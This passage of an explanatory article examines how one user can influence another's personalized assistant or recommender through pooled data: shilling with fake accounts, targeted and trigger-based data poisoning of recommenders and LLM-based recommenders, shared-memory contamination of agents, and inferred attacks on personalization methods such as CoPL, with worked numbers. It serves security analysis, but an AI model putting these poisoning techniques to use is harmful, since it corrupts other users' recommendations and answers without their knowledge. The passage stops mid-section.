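# Can one user manipulate another's personalized AI model through shared data?

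## What is shared when assistants are personalized

A personalized assistant adapts its answers to the person who uses it. Most of today's assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Recommender systems similarly personalize suggestions for films, products and news. One user can manipulate another's personalized model wherever the first user's contributions reach it, and how easily depends on how they reach it. If an assistant adapts only by reading its owner's notes, a stranger cannot change those notes, though the model that reads them may still be open to influence. Manipulation is easier if the provider retrains the model on everybody's votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and up or down votes, can change such a model for everyone. Below, "target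 user" means the person whose answers or recommendations an attacker wants to change.

### Why systems pool data

Systems pool users' data because they have almost no data on a new user. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the useful data into fixed attributes such as age and occupation, interaction history, text the user has written, and explicit choices between pairs of answers.

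*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask an assistant how best to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols. The other has no medical background and wants simple steps in plain language. Neither mentions their background or what kind of answer they want. The assistant can ask a few questions, but such a request leaves dozens of preferences open, and each person cares about only a few of them. Other people's records help because preferences tend to be correlated. For instance, users who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

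In its simplest version, the method that Bose and colleagues propose predicts each preference v as

v = β · z + noise

where z encodes the answers this user has given so far, and β is a set of weights that turns those answers into predictions about everything the assistant did not ask. The user supplies z, in their experiments by answering five questions. The weights β come from other people's complete profiles. Anyone who could add enough false profiles to that collection would change β, and with it the advice that the back-pain patient gets. (That is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.)

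A provider could instead wait until each user has produced enough data for a model of their own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, says that training a model to one person's preferences takes a lot of that person's data, and that the model may fit quirks in the little it has. Zhang and colleagues describe a compromise in which the system assigns a newcomer to a group of similar users and adapts to the group. This works with limited data, but it also means the group's behavior partly shapes the newcomer's assistant.

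### The techniques involved

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's tastes from the recorded choices of similar users. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe the common nearest-neighbor version. The system stores everyone's ratings and purchases, finds the users whose histories are most similar to the target user's, and predicts the target's rating of a product from, for example, a weighted average of their ratings. Someone who makes their own history similar enough to the target's can therefore change the prediction by rating the product.

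A user embedding, such as z in the formula above, is a list of numbers that represents a user. Similar users have embeddings that are close together. A system with embeddings doesn't need to look up a user's neighbors, because the part that turns embeddings into predictions has already learned from the whole population.

A reward model predicts how much people, or one person, will like an answer. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to fit the recorded choices. Preference tuning further trains the language model itself on such choices, often using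 a reward model.

The choices may come from one user or from many. Choices from many users can be merged by majority vote, or each user can have an embedding that lets one reward model give different scores for different people. Dong and colleagues found that a method trained on other users could adapt to a new user with 30 to 300 preference pairs and perform nearly as well as reward models trained on that person's full data.

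In retrieval, the system searches a store of documents, notes or past conversations before the model answers. It adds the entries most relevant to the request to the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

### Four places where personalization can live

The security of each personalization technique depends on who can change the data or model parameters it uses. Private state is data or model parameters that only one user's activity can change and only that user's requests can read. A shared pool is any store of data, feedback, memories or model updates from several users that affects the output more than one user gets. Most products use both.

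| Where personalization lives | Private state | What comes from a shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Text profile in the prompt | The profile, if only the user's own activity can change it | The training of the models that write and read the profile |
| Retrieved documents | A store that holds only this user's records and answers only this user's requests | Common documents, memories and past solutions; sometimes the training of the search model |
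| Personal parameters | The numbers that training fits to this user alone | Components that training fits to many users |
| Base model common to all | None | Whatever the model learned from users' conversations and feedback |

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers tests of 14 models in which a matching one-paragraph profile, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement with the user more than any other added context. The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) stood between the profile and the question. Conversation that revealed a persona also raised agreement, even when the persona was someone else's. Text in the prompt therefore influences the response whether or not it belongs to the person asking, so a profile's privacy depends on the rule about who may write to it. This rule now affects many people because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude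 all have persistent memory, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Families that share one account already break the rule, since several people write to the same profile.

Retrieval can be private, pooled, or both at once. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both, for an organization where each employee has their own instance of the same agent (an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering). The agents pool their experience of how to do a job, but each employee's preferences stay in a separate store. For example, a procedure for writing a piece of code may suit the whole office, though one programmer's naming convention may not. The pooled procedure therefore includes an instruction to look up the naming convention, which the agent finds in its own user's store.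 The system fixes the user's identity for that lookup, so the agent cannot search a colleague's preferences by mistake, but a colleague's pooled procedure can still change what the agent does.

Personal parameters are the place where the word "personal" is least reliable. Developers usually personalize a language model's weights with an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a base that stays fixed. *Aplaud* (2026) contains the formula for one such method:

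W_u = W₀ + s₁AB + s₂A_uB_u

W₀ is the base model, AB is an adapter common to all users, and A_uB_u is the adapter of user u; s₁ and s₂ weight the two adapters. Only the last term is private. Other designs make that term smaller or omit it. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems with a single adapter for all users, which distinguish users by an ID or an embedding. It also describes Per-Pcs, which splits users' adapters into pieces, stores them in a shared pool, and assembles a new user's adapter from other people's pieces.

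*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adapters trained separately for each user have in common. A set of 32 directions learned from one group of users captured 54.1% to 67.9% of other users' adapter updates, by a measure of their size, while random directions captured 0.78%. The researchers used this overlap to build a system that fits eight numbers to each user, compared with 4.19 million in a fully private adapter. The user's history also determines which shared components the system uses, but all of those components were learned from other people's data. The experiments concern accuracy and storage, so one can only infer that false data from the source users would reach every later user's "personal" model, and that eight numbers leave little room to correct it.

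All users share the base model, including those who have switched personalization off. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups it with retrieval systems, caches and memory layers as "shared AI infrastructure", which connects people who have separate accounts and never see each other. Only three of the 58 studies in the paper's review dealt with this kind of connection, while more than thirty dealt with people who knowingly use one assistant together.

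### How to define influence

Cross-user influence is the change in a target user's output caused by another user's contribution to the shared pool. To measure it, one runs the system twice with the same request and the same private state, once with the contributor's data in the pool and once without it.

Yan and Van Roy define "distortion" in recommender systems as the difference between the predictions an algorithm makes from honest ratings alone and those it makes after manipulators add theirs, averaged over the products a user inspects. They acknowledge that this average can stay low even when the prediction for one product changes a lot, and an attacker may care only about that product.

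In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for agents with a shared memory. They save a copy of the memory, let one user's conversation add to it, and then give a later user's request to the agent with each version. They repeat each test three times because a language model's answers to the same request can vary by chance. If the first user's data went into training instead of a memory, the comparison would require training a second model on all the other data, which takes far more computation.

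### What an attacker controls and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker can control. In data poisoning the attacker adds or alters training data in order to change what the trained model does. In model poisoning the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. For an assistant or recommender with many users, the means within an ordinary user's reach are these:

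- accounts, including fake accounts that one person runs under several identities, each with its own say in the pool
- ratings, clicks and purchases, which feed collaborative filtering
- prompts and conversations, which can end up in a shared memory or in training data
- votes on answers, which feed reward models and preference tuning
- model updates, in federated learning, where users' devices keep their data and send only changes to the model to a server.

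Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, point out that attackers usually cannot see the system's data or algorithm, that every false record costs money, and that the records must look ordinary enough to survive screening. Attackers can get around some of these limits by practicing on a substitute model of their own. It follows from the four places above that an attacker who is also a customer of the assistant has a further advantage, because their own account will show whether a change to the shared model has gone through, but it will not show how the target's private state affects that change.

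Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade the whole service, typically by a competitor, from attacks that promote or demote particular items, typically by a vendor. The vendor may want to reach all users or one group. To reach a single person, an attacker needs a path that affects that person differently from others. With collaborative filtering, the attacker can imitate the target's history. In a pooled memory, the attacker can write about a subject the target is likely to ask about. A change to the base model affects every user unless the attacker can tie it to something only the target would type.

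### Influence, leakage and manipulation

Influence changes another person's model, while leakage reveals data from it. NIST classifies them separately, as integrity violations and privacy compromises, and a system can have either problem without the other. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a leak in which a search over pooled memories returned another user's entries. Chen and colleagues report on an application designed for one person on one computer that ran on a shared server, where two users' sessions relied on a cache that did not distinguish between them. A fault like that may let data pass in both directions, but fixing one problem does not always fix the other. For example, federated learning keeps raw data on users' devices but still lets every device influence the shared model. Passing a privacy audit is therefore not evidence that other people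 cannot change a user's answers.

Honest users change each other's results all the time, and in a pooled system that is the purpose, so influence alone is not manipulation. Even without an attack, the results can be unwelcome. In one of the datasets that Dong and colleagues used, a majority vote among eight simulated users matched the preferences of one of them on only 33% of answer pairs, so a reward model trained on the merged votes would mostly give that user the opposite of what they wanted.

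Yang and colleagues give a workplace example. A user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which the agent stores. A later user, who means the calendar year, asks for the same count and gets a wrong number with no warning. In their tests, harmless remarks of this kind changed 57% to 71% of later users' results. The researchers tested only requests that were related to the remarks and that the agent otherwise got right, so the figures don't measure how often such requests would follow such remarks in an ordinary office. They say they aim to find cases where shared state changes an answer for the wrong reason, while leaving useful transfer alone.

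Manipulation differs from other influence in being intentional. NIST's definition of an integrity violation includes "deliberate interference" that makes a system's output serve the adversary's objective. The pooled data may not show that intent. A five-star rating from a satisfied customer and one from an account the seller controls can be identical records with identical effects. A designer can measure and limit influence without knowing anyone's motives, but calling it manipulation requires evidence about the people behind the accounts.

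## How fake accounts change other people's recommendations

Recommender systems learned from strangers' data long before assistants did, and researchers have tested attacks on recommender systems for more than twenty years. In these attacks, known as shilling, someone opens fake accounts and fills them with ratings or purchases, usually to make the system recommend a product more or less often. The experiments show how many fake accounts it takes to change what another person sees, and what the attacker has to know about that person.

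### A worked example

For example, a site where people rate films from 1 to 5 might use the nearest-neighbor method described above to predict how a target user would rate a film she has not seen. Among the users who have rated the film, the site picks as her neighbors the five whose past ratings have the highest correlation with hers, then averages their ratings of it.

Suppose her five neighbors, from most to least similar, gave the film 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1. Her predicted rating is their average, 2.0, which is too low for the system to recommend the film. Someone then opens two accounts, copies her ratings into both, and gives the film a 5 from each. These accounts resemble her more closely than any real user does, so they replace the two least similar neighbors, who gave 3 and 1. Her predicted rating rises to (2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.2.

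Many systems also weight each neighbor's rating by similarity, which helps the attacker. If the copies have a similarity of 1.0 and the three remaining neighbors 0.5 each, the prediction rises to 3.7. Five copies would fill the neighborhood and raise the prediction to 5.0. The number of honest users has little effect, because the fake accounts compete for only five places.

The attacker needed the target's ratings, or enough of them for the fake accounts to outrank her real neighbors, and had to know or guess that the system works with neighbors. The attacker did not need the program code or the exact size of the neighborhood. Fake accounts that rated only the film would have failed because they would have resembled nobody. *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, notes that attacks on neighbor-based systems in general require the fake profiles to end up in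 real users' neighborhoods.

One might expect a target with a long history to be safer, since each new rating gives the system another chance to tell her apart from the copies. Yan and Van Roy found that this does not generally hold for nearest-neighbor systems. As a user rates more products, honest neighbors can drop out while manipulated ones stay in. (They prove that some other algorithms do improve with longer histories.)

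### Fake profiles for people the attacker does not know

A vendor who wants many customers usually has no real person's history to copy, so the vendor has to invent histories that resemble those of many real people. In the classic invented histories, the fake account gives the promoted item the top rating. Researchers group these histories by how the account rates all the other items.

| Profile | Ratings of other items | What the attacker must know |
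|---|---|---|
| Random | Items picked at random, with ratings scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Items picked at random, each rated close to its own average | Every such item's average |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few items that almost everyone likes, plus random ones | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top ratings for items that one audience loves, low ratings for random others | What that audience loves |

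The same accounts can demote a competitor's product by giving it the lowest rating instead. In the worked example, two copies that rated the film 1 would have lowered the prediction from 2.0 to 1.6.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, made an early systematic study of random and average fake profiles. They injected the profiles into a large set of movie ratings to find out whether the choice of algorithm matters, which items are easiest to push, and whether the site's operator could detect the attack. They also asked whether it matters if the site shows predicted ratings or a list of recommendations. It can matter a good deal, because a film whose predicted rating jumps from 2.0 to 3.2 will still not appear in a top-ten list if ten other films score higher. Most later studies therefore report the hit rate, the share of users who find the promoted item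 among their first 10 or 20 recommendations.

Lam and Riedl compared user-based systems, like the one above, with item-based ones. An item-based system recommends products similar to those the user already likes, treating two products as similar if the same people buy both or rate them alike. Suppose 100 people have bought product A and two of them also bought product B. If ten fake accounts buy both, the share of A's buyers who also bought B rises from 2% to about 11%. If A had 10,000 buyers, 200 of whom bought B, the same ten accounts would raise the share only from 2.0% to 2.1%. An attacker therefore needs more fake accounts to link B to a popular product, though that link would reach more people.

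Item-based systems resist many of the classic profiles but not the segment profile. For example, a publisher promoting a new horror novel could have fake accounts give top marks to it and to half a dozen well-known horror novels, and low marks to a random selection of other books. In a user-based system, these accounts correlate strongly with real horror fans and enter their neighborhoods. In an item-based system, the matching high ratings lead the system to treat the new novel as similar to the well-known ones. Recommendations change little for people who don't read horror, but the publisher isn't trying to reach them.

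Burke, Mobasher, Bhaumik and colleagues (2005) found this attack highly effective against both kinds of system. They stressed that it requires little knowledge of the system, because anyone can name the books that horror readers love. For the same reason, it is the most useful of the classic attack profiles against a single person. An attacker who knows one strong taste of a colleague or relative can target everyone who shares it, including that person, without seeing their account, though many bystanders will see the same manipulated recommendations.

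Yan and Van Roy recount that someone manipulated Amazon's recommender into suggesting a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. They add that the motive may not have been commercial. The manipulation affected people because they had just viewed the guide's page, so the manipulators did not need to know who they were.

### Computing the best fake profiles

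The classic fake profiles follow rules of thumb. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have instead computed the fake ratings that most help the promoted item.

An early target was matrix factorization, a method that gives every user u an embedding p_u and every item i an embedding q_i, and predicts the rating as the product p_u · q_i. Training looks for the embeddings that minimize

Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + c (Σ ‖p_u‖² + Σ ‖q_i‖²)

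where r_ui are the known ratings and the term with c discourages large numbers. Fake accounts add their own ratings to the first sum, so training adjusts the item embeddings to fit them as well. The target user's own embedding still depends mostly on her own ratings, but the system multiplies it by item embeddings that strangers have helped to set.

For each set of fake ratings under consideration, the attacker must work out what model the provider's training would produce and how highly that model would rank the promoted item. The attacker usually starts with a guess, trains a substitute model on the real and fake data together, and calculates whether raising or lowering each fake rating would improve the item's ranking. The attacker then adjusts the ratings, rounds them to values the site accepts, and repeats the process.

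Repeated training is slow. Influence functions avoid some of it by estimating what one added record z does to a trained model:

change in score ≈ −∇s · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here s is the promoted item's score for a target user, ℓ(z) is the model's error on the new record, and ∇ denotes derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and it measures how strongly the existing data constrain the parameters. H is large where honest ratings are plentiful, so one more record changes little there. The formula is accurate only for small changes, but it explains why obscure items are easier to promote than famous ones. A provider could also use it to estimate one user's influence on another without training a second model.

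Graph-based recommenders represent users and items as points, with a line connecting each user to every item they liked. They compute each point's embedding from those of the points connected to it, over several rounds, so information travels along paths. In *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the three-step paths from a target user to a promoted item. Each path goes from the target to an item she liked, then to another user who liked it, then to the promoted item, which that user also liked. Each user who likes the promoted item therefore adds as many paths as they have likes in common with the target. If the target has liked 12 films, a user who likes the promoted item and two of those films adds two paths, while a fake account that likes the promoted item and all 12 films adds 12.

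The path count closely matches what a recommender will predict, with a rank correlation of 0.9998 for matrix factorization and similar results for other collaborative-filtering models. So copying the target's history, which worked against nearest-neighbor systems, also works against systems that don't look up neighbors.

### Attacks on chosen users

Most shilling research measures how many users across the whole population see the promoted item. Wang and colleagues instead picked a small group, usually 50 people, and asked how an attacker should divide a fixed number of fake accounts among them. This is the closest case in the recommender literature to one user manipulating a specific other user.

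Some people are harder to reach than others. Going from four fake accounts to five may do nothing for one person and push the item into another person's list, depending on how close the item already is to what each of them likes. The method therefore estimates, for each target user u and each small number t, the probability Y_u(t) that the item enters u's list if t fake accounts imitate u. An attacker with a substitute model can simulate the attack about ten times for each t and count the successes. Without a substitute model, the path count gives an estimate. The attacker then chooses the numbers t_u that make

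Σ Y_u(t_u) as large as possible, with Σ t_u ≤ N

where N is the total number of fake accounts. This is the problem of packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit, and a standard algorithm solves it. Finally, an existing attack method fills in the fake profiles, with the target users as templates. "Uplift" is a marketing term for the extra purchases that a promotion causes. Here it means the extra probability that a fake account causes, which is cross-user influence under another name.

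The researchers tested the method on film ratings (MovieLens-1M, with 5,950 users after filtering), Amazon game reviews and Yelp reviews. The main comparison allowed 100 fake accounts, or two for each target user, which is 1.7% of the number of real users in the film data. To make the task difficult, the researchers chose targets who were hard to attack and who had shown some interest in the promoted item's category but had interacted with it fewer than ten times.

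These results are for 50 target users in the film data, with an attacker who could see 20% of the real users' histories. AIA is an existing method that generates fake profiles with a neural network.

| Attack | Target users with the promoted film in their top 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Segment profiles | 2% |
| AIA, aimed at all users | 2% |
| AIA, aimed at the 50 | 38% |
| AIA, aimed at the 50, accounts divided by path count | 40% |
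| AIA, aimed at the 50, accounts divided by simulation | 44% |

Aiming an existing attack at the chosen people added 36 percentage points, while the method's way of dividing up the accounts added six. A provider who measures shilling by its effect on the average user could therefore see no effect from a method that reaches more than a third of its targets once it is aimed. The segment profiles probably failed because the targets had little history in the category and so did not look like its fans.

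Seeing more data helped the attacker only a little, raising AIA's best result from 42% with a tenth of the histories visible to 48% with four fifths. The attack did better against a neural recommender and a graph-based one than against plain matrix factorization. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the more advanced models fit all the data, including the fake part, more closely. Removing the accounts flagged by a detector weakened the attack but did not stop it.

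The experiments measured effects on groups, so the effect on a single target must be partly inferred. In a case study of five users, adding a third fake account raised one person's estimated probability of seeing the item by 0.2, while for some of the others the probability stayed low at every number of accounts tried. An attacker targeting one person could use every fake account on them, and would probably succeed quickly or hardly at all, depending on how far the item is from that person's tastes. Wang and colleagues also left open how the fake accounts aimed at one target affect the other targets.

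*The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack on the feed of a single user, a language-model agent. The attacker adds posts tailored to the agent's biography, and the platform amplifies them because it shows more of whatever the agent likes.

### How few accounts are enough

The attacks in earlier research needed fake accounts amounting to at least 1% of all users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. Skeptics have long argued that this makes attacking a large platform infeasible. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of fake accounts needed by going through a second product.

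Their attack starts by finding a "trigger" item that the target audience could easily come to like. To find it, the attacker trains a substitute model and tests each item to see which responds most to a single round of optimization. The attacker then includes both the trigger and the promoted item in the fake profiles. Further optimization promotes both items at once, with equal weight. The system begins to recommend the trigger to the audience, and then recommends the promoted item too because the two occur together so often.

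In a set of Amazon book reviews, ten fake accounts (0.1% of the users in the attacker's data) raised the promoted book's top-20 hit rate in the target group from zero to 1.14%. Five accounts raised it to 0.38%. An earlier optimized attack with the same number of accounts did not raise it at all. These target users had similar tastes. When the researchers drew the target group at random from all users, ten accounts raised the hit rate to only 0.40%, so targeting users with similar tastes, as the segment attack did, still gives attackers an advantage in newer systems.

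A hit rate of 1.14% means about one person in 88 sees the book. That could be useful to a vendor on a large platform, but it is close to useless for someone who wants to reach one particular person, for whom the uplift attack is the more relevant result. In the film data, the smallest attack used a single fake account, or 0.05% of users, and the hit rate on one recommender rose from 5.8% to 6.2%. The rate without any attack differed by about as much between two runs, so this increase may be due to chance.

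The 2026 attacks have larger effects. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which language-model agents operate the fake accounts and a coordinating agent changes the plan from round to round. For unpopular films in MovieLens-100K, a small dataset, the top-10 hit rate under matrix factorization was 0.18% without an attack, 0.41% with random profiles, 0.62% with bandwagon profiles and 4.0% with the agents. In the Netflix data, the agents raised it from 0.06% to 1.8%. The effect grew steadily as the fake accounts increased from 0.5% to 3% of users. It also depended on the language model. In one comparison, the hit rate was 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5.

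The largest reported effects come from attacks on recommenders built on language models. Such a system gives each product a short code and trains a language model to predict the next code in a user's history, much as an ordinary language model predicts the next word in a sentence. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked one based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Each of their fake histories ends with a popular "trigger" product followed by the promoted one. After training on these histories, the model predicts the promoted product as a likely next purchase for real users who last bought the trigger.

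| Dataset | Rise in top-10 hit rate, 0.5% fake histories | Rise with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, industrial products | 36.7 points | 52.4 points |
| Amazon, office products | 21.5 points | 33.9 points |
| MicroLens, short videos | 23.2 points | 23.0 points |

The percentages cover only histories that end in the trigger, so they are not comparable with hit rates over all users. In one case, a customer had bought cutting oil, an angle gauge and then the trigger, a digital caliper. The promoted metal clamp was not among the clean model's first 50 suggestions, but it ranked first after the poisoning.

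Most of this effect comes from the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues used random histories that ended in the promoted product without the trigger before it, the hit rate rose by 0.1 points at 1% of the industrial data. It rose by 43.3 points when they inserted the trigger into otherwise random histories. As in the Amazon incident, the latest item in a user's history determines whether they see the manipulated recommendation. To reach one person this way, an attacker would have to know something that person has just bought or is about to buy, and everyone else who buys it would get the same recommendation.

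### What the experiments let the attacker know

Researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's type and parameters, and black-box if the attacker does not. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that black-box attackers compensate by training a local substitute or querying the real system. The label covers only knowledge of the model, so a black-box attacker can still have a great deal of other people's data. All four of the recent attacks above count as black-box.

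| Attack | What the attacker had | Could an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift (Wang and colleagues) | Histories of 10% to 80% of real users, with the targets' own as templates | Only where histories are public |
| IndirectAD (Mao and colleagues) | Half of the dataset's users in the experiments | Only if the platform, or a very similar one, has released data |
| Agents (Nguyen and colleagues) | The lists shown to the fake accounts; the written procedure also takes the full table of real interactions as an input | The lists, yes; the table, no |
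| AlignPoison (Zhang and colleagues) | The product catalog, and an interface that returns recommendations for any history | The catalog, yes; the interface, if the provider offers one |

Of these, AlignPoison depends least on privileged knowledge. The attacker uses the interface to find convincing products to put before the trigger, and in the video data that search more than doubled the effect at 1%. In the office data, it raised the gain only from 33.5 to 33.9 points. An outsider who lacked the interface but knew which product was popular would have done nearly as well there by filling the rest of each history at random.

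Mao and colleagues argue that their requirement is realistic, partly because Amazon has published large sets of reviews for research. They also warn that data from an unrelated platform might not transfer, and that their results are not direct evidence about commercial systems. The other three experiments are not direct evidence either, because the researchers added the fake profiles to a public dataset and trained a recommender on the result. A real attacker would first have to register the accounts and keep them open until the provider next trained its model.

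### Signs that a recommender is exposed

A designer can look for the following without running an attack.

- A handful of accounts can decide a recommendation. This is so with small neighborhoods and with items that few people have rated. *Properties of shilling*, a university lecture, adds items on which ratings vary widely. A useful check is to count how many accounts contributed to a given recommendation, and how many of them are new.
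- Strangers can read users' histories, for example through public reviews under a stable name or through datasets the company has released. Copying a target requires exactly this.
- New accounts are free and their ratings count in full at once. Yan and Van Roy discuss asking for a credit card number, or learning only from purchases. They note that a card check would drive people away from services that sell nothing, and that a system restricted to purchases loses the information in page views.
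- The latest item a person viewed or bought largely determines the next recommendation. An attacker then needs to know only that item.
- Anyone can see what the system recommends for an invented history, through a programming interface or simply by opening an account and clicking around. This gives an attacker a way to practice.
- The provider has replaced a simple model with a neural or graph-based one and has not repeated its tests with fake accounts.
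- The provider monitors only average accuracy. In the AlignPoison experiments, accuracy for users whose histories did not end in a trigger stayed stable on both Amazon datasets and fell slightly on the videos, while the recommendations after a trigger changed drastically.

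## Language models that borrow from similar users or contrast them

Collaborative filtering has spread from recommending films and products to personalizing language models. Some methods score answers for a new user by averaging the preferences of similar people. Others build a personal model out of parts of other people's models, or put similar people's documents in the prompt. Two methods instead describe a user by how that user differs from people who reviewed the same products. All these methods let strangers' data affect the output the target user gets, and the published formulas show how and with what weight.

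Nobody appears to have published an attack on any of the seven methods described below (CoPL, PReF, Per-Pcs, CFRAG, ClusterRAG, DPL and DEP). The accuracy figures come from their developers' tests on honest data. The statements about what an attacker could do are inferences from the methods' designs, and the strength of such attacks has not been measured.

### Averaging the preferences of similar people

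*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that learns individual tastes from very few votes, in which a user picks the better of two answers to the same question. The method builds a graph with a point for every user and every answer. Positive lines connect each user to the answers they preferred, and negative lines connect them to the ones they rejected. As in graph-based recommenders, a neural network turns the graph into an embedding for each point, and the product of a user's embedding and an answer's embedding predicts how much the user would like that answer.

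The user embeddings then steer a language model that can score answers nobody has voted on. Its weights for user u are a fixed base plus

ΔW_u = A_sB_s + w_i A_iB_i

where A_sB_s is an adapter that all users share and A_iB_i is one of eight further adapters. A small network chooses that one from the user's embedding, separately at each layer of the model, and w_i is the weight it assigns. In the experiments, users with similar preferences tended to get the same adapter.

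Strangers' votes therefore affect an established user in three ways: they train the shared adapter; they train the chosen adapter, which learns mostly from people with similar embeddings; and they change the embeddings of the answers, and through them the embeddings of everyone who voted on those answers. The embedding formula divides each positive vote's effect by √(n_u · n_r), where n_u is the number of answers the voter has preferred and n_r is the number of people who preferred the answer. If a fake account has preferred eight answers, its vote is multiplied by 1/4 for an answer that two people preferred and by 1/20 for one that 50 people preferred, so the attacker gains most where honest data are scarce, as in older recommenders.

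A newcomer is more exposed. Someone who joins after training has no embedding, so the system asks for a few votes, finds existing users who preferred at least one of the same answers, and averages their embeddings. The weight of neighbor v in this average is

weight_v = exp(γ_v / κ) / Σ exp(γ_w / κ)

where the sum runs over all the neighbors w. The score γ_v is

γ_v = Σ log σ(s_va − s_vb)

The sum is over the newcomer's votes, where a is the answer the newcomer preferred, b is the one they rejected, and s is the neighbor's predicted liking for an answer. The score is the logarithm of the model's probability that the neighbor would have cast all the same votes, so a perfect match would score zero. The temperature κ sets how strongly the average favors the best matches.

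Suppose a newcomer has cast eight votes and has 20 honest neighbors, each with a score of −4.0. A score of −4.0 means that the model gives each honest neighbor a probability of about 61% of agreeing with a typical vote. One fake account scores −0.8, or about 90% per vote. With a temperature of 1, the honest neighbors contribute 20 × e^−4.0 ≈ 0.37 in total and the fake account contributes e^−0.8 ≈ 0.45. The fake account's share of the weight is

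0.45 / (0.45 + 0.37) ≈ 55%

One account out of 21 thus supplies more than half of the newcomer's embedding. In an equal average, it would supply 5%.

The result depends on no honest user matching equally well. If one of the 20 also scored −0.8, the fake account's share would fall to 36%. A higher temperature also lowers the share, to 10% at κ = 4 in the original example.

Twenty neighbors is a realistic number for the sparse data CoPL is meant for. In one test setup, 10,000 simulated users each voted on eight of 25,993 pairs of answers, so each pair had about three voters. A newcomer who votes on eight pairs therefore has at least one pair in common with about 25 users, and only those who agreed with at least one of the newcomer's votes count as neighbors. Choi and colleagues also tried a wider neighborhood, which includes neighbors of neighbors, and found no significant difference in accuracy.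 With 200 honest neighbors at −4.0, the fake account would get 11% of the weight, but the attacker could open more accounts.

The weighting does improve accuracy. With four groups of simulated users with different preferences, CoPL predicted new users' choices correctly 61.6% of the time in one setup and 62.0% in another. When it averaged the neighbors equally, its accuracy was 59.9% and 59.4%. A reward model that did not distinguish between users reached 55.7%. Equal weighting therefore keeps most of the gain over that model, and it would take away the fake account's main advantage.

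An attacker gains nothing from a perfect copy of the target, since borrowing from it would only confirm what the target already likes. The fake account has to agree with the target on the questions the system asks and disagree on something else, for example by voting for answers that flatter the reader. Two features of the design make this harder than adding a 5 to a copied list of film ratings. The score depends on the fake account's embedding rather than its raw votes, so votes for flattery may also make the account a worse match. The language model also uses only one of the eight adapters at each layer, so a shift in the newcomer's embedding may have little effect until it is large enough to switch adapters.

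### Fitting a few personal numbers

PReF, from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, does not use neighbors. It assumes that everyone's taste is a different mixture of the same few ingredients:

r_u(answer) = λ₁φ₁(answer) + λ₂φ₂(answer) + … + λ_Jφ_J(answer)

Each φ is a component that scores answers the same way for all users, and the λ's are one user's coefficients. A neural network learns the components from many people's votes. Training begins with a matrix factorization of the table of users and votes, then adjusts the components and coefficients together to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

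For a new user, the system keeps the components fixed and fits only the coefficients, using 10 to 20 of that user's own votes and no data from other accounts. So a fake account that perfectly resembles the target gets no extra weight, whereas in CoPL it could dominate the result.

An attacker could still influence other users through the components. Suppose many fake accounts vote for short answers, and especially for short answers that recommend a certain brand. One component might then come to reward both brevity and the brand. A newcomer who likes short answers would get a high coefficient on that component, so their model would also favor the brand. The newcomer could correct this only if another component separated brevity from the brand. Such an attack would reach everyone who likes short answers, as a segment attack reaches everyone who likes horror novels. But it would have to outweigh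 all the honest votes that shape the component, so it probably requires many more accounts than the attack on a CoPL newcomer.

PReF also uses the components to choose its questions. It asks the user about the pair of answers for which its prediction of their preference is least certain. Corrupted components could therefore lead it to ask uninformative questions, which would make the fit worse even though it uses only the user's own votes.

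In tests with simulated users, five votes from a newcomer were enough for PReF to predict that person's preferences better than a standard reward model did. In a trial with real people, PReF's answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. People who have voted a great deal have a fully private alternative, a reward model trained on their own votes alone. Dong and colleagues found that this was a strong baseline, which methods that learn across users beat by at most 6%.

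### Assembling a personal model from other people's

With Per-Pcs, the system that assembles adapters from a shared pool, the user's own data select the parts but do not train them. In Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, this works as follows:

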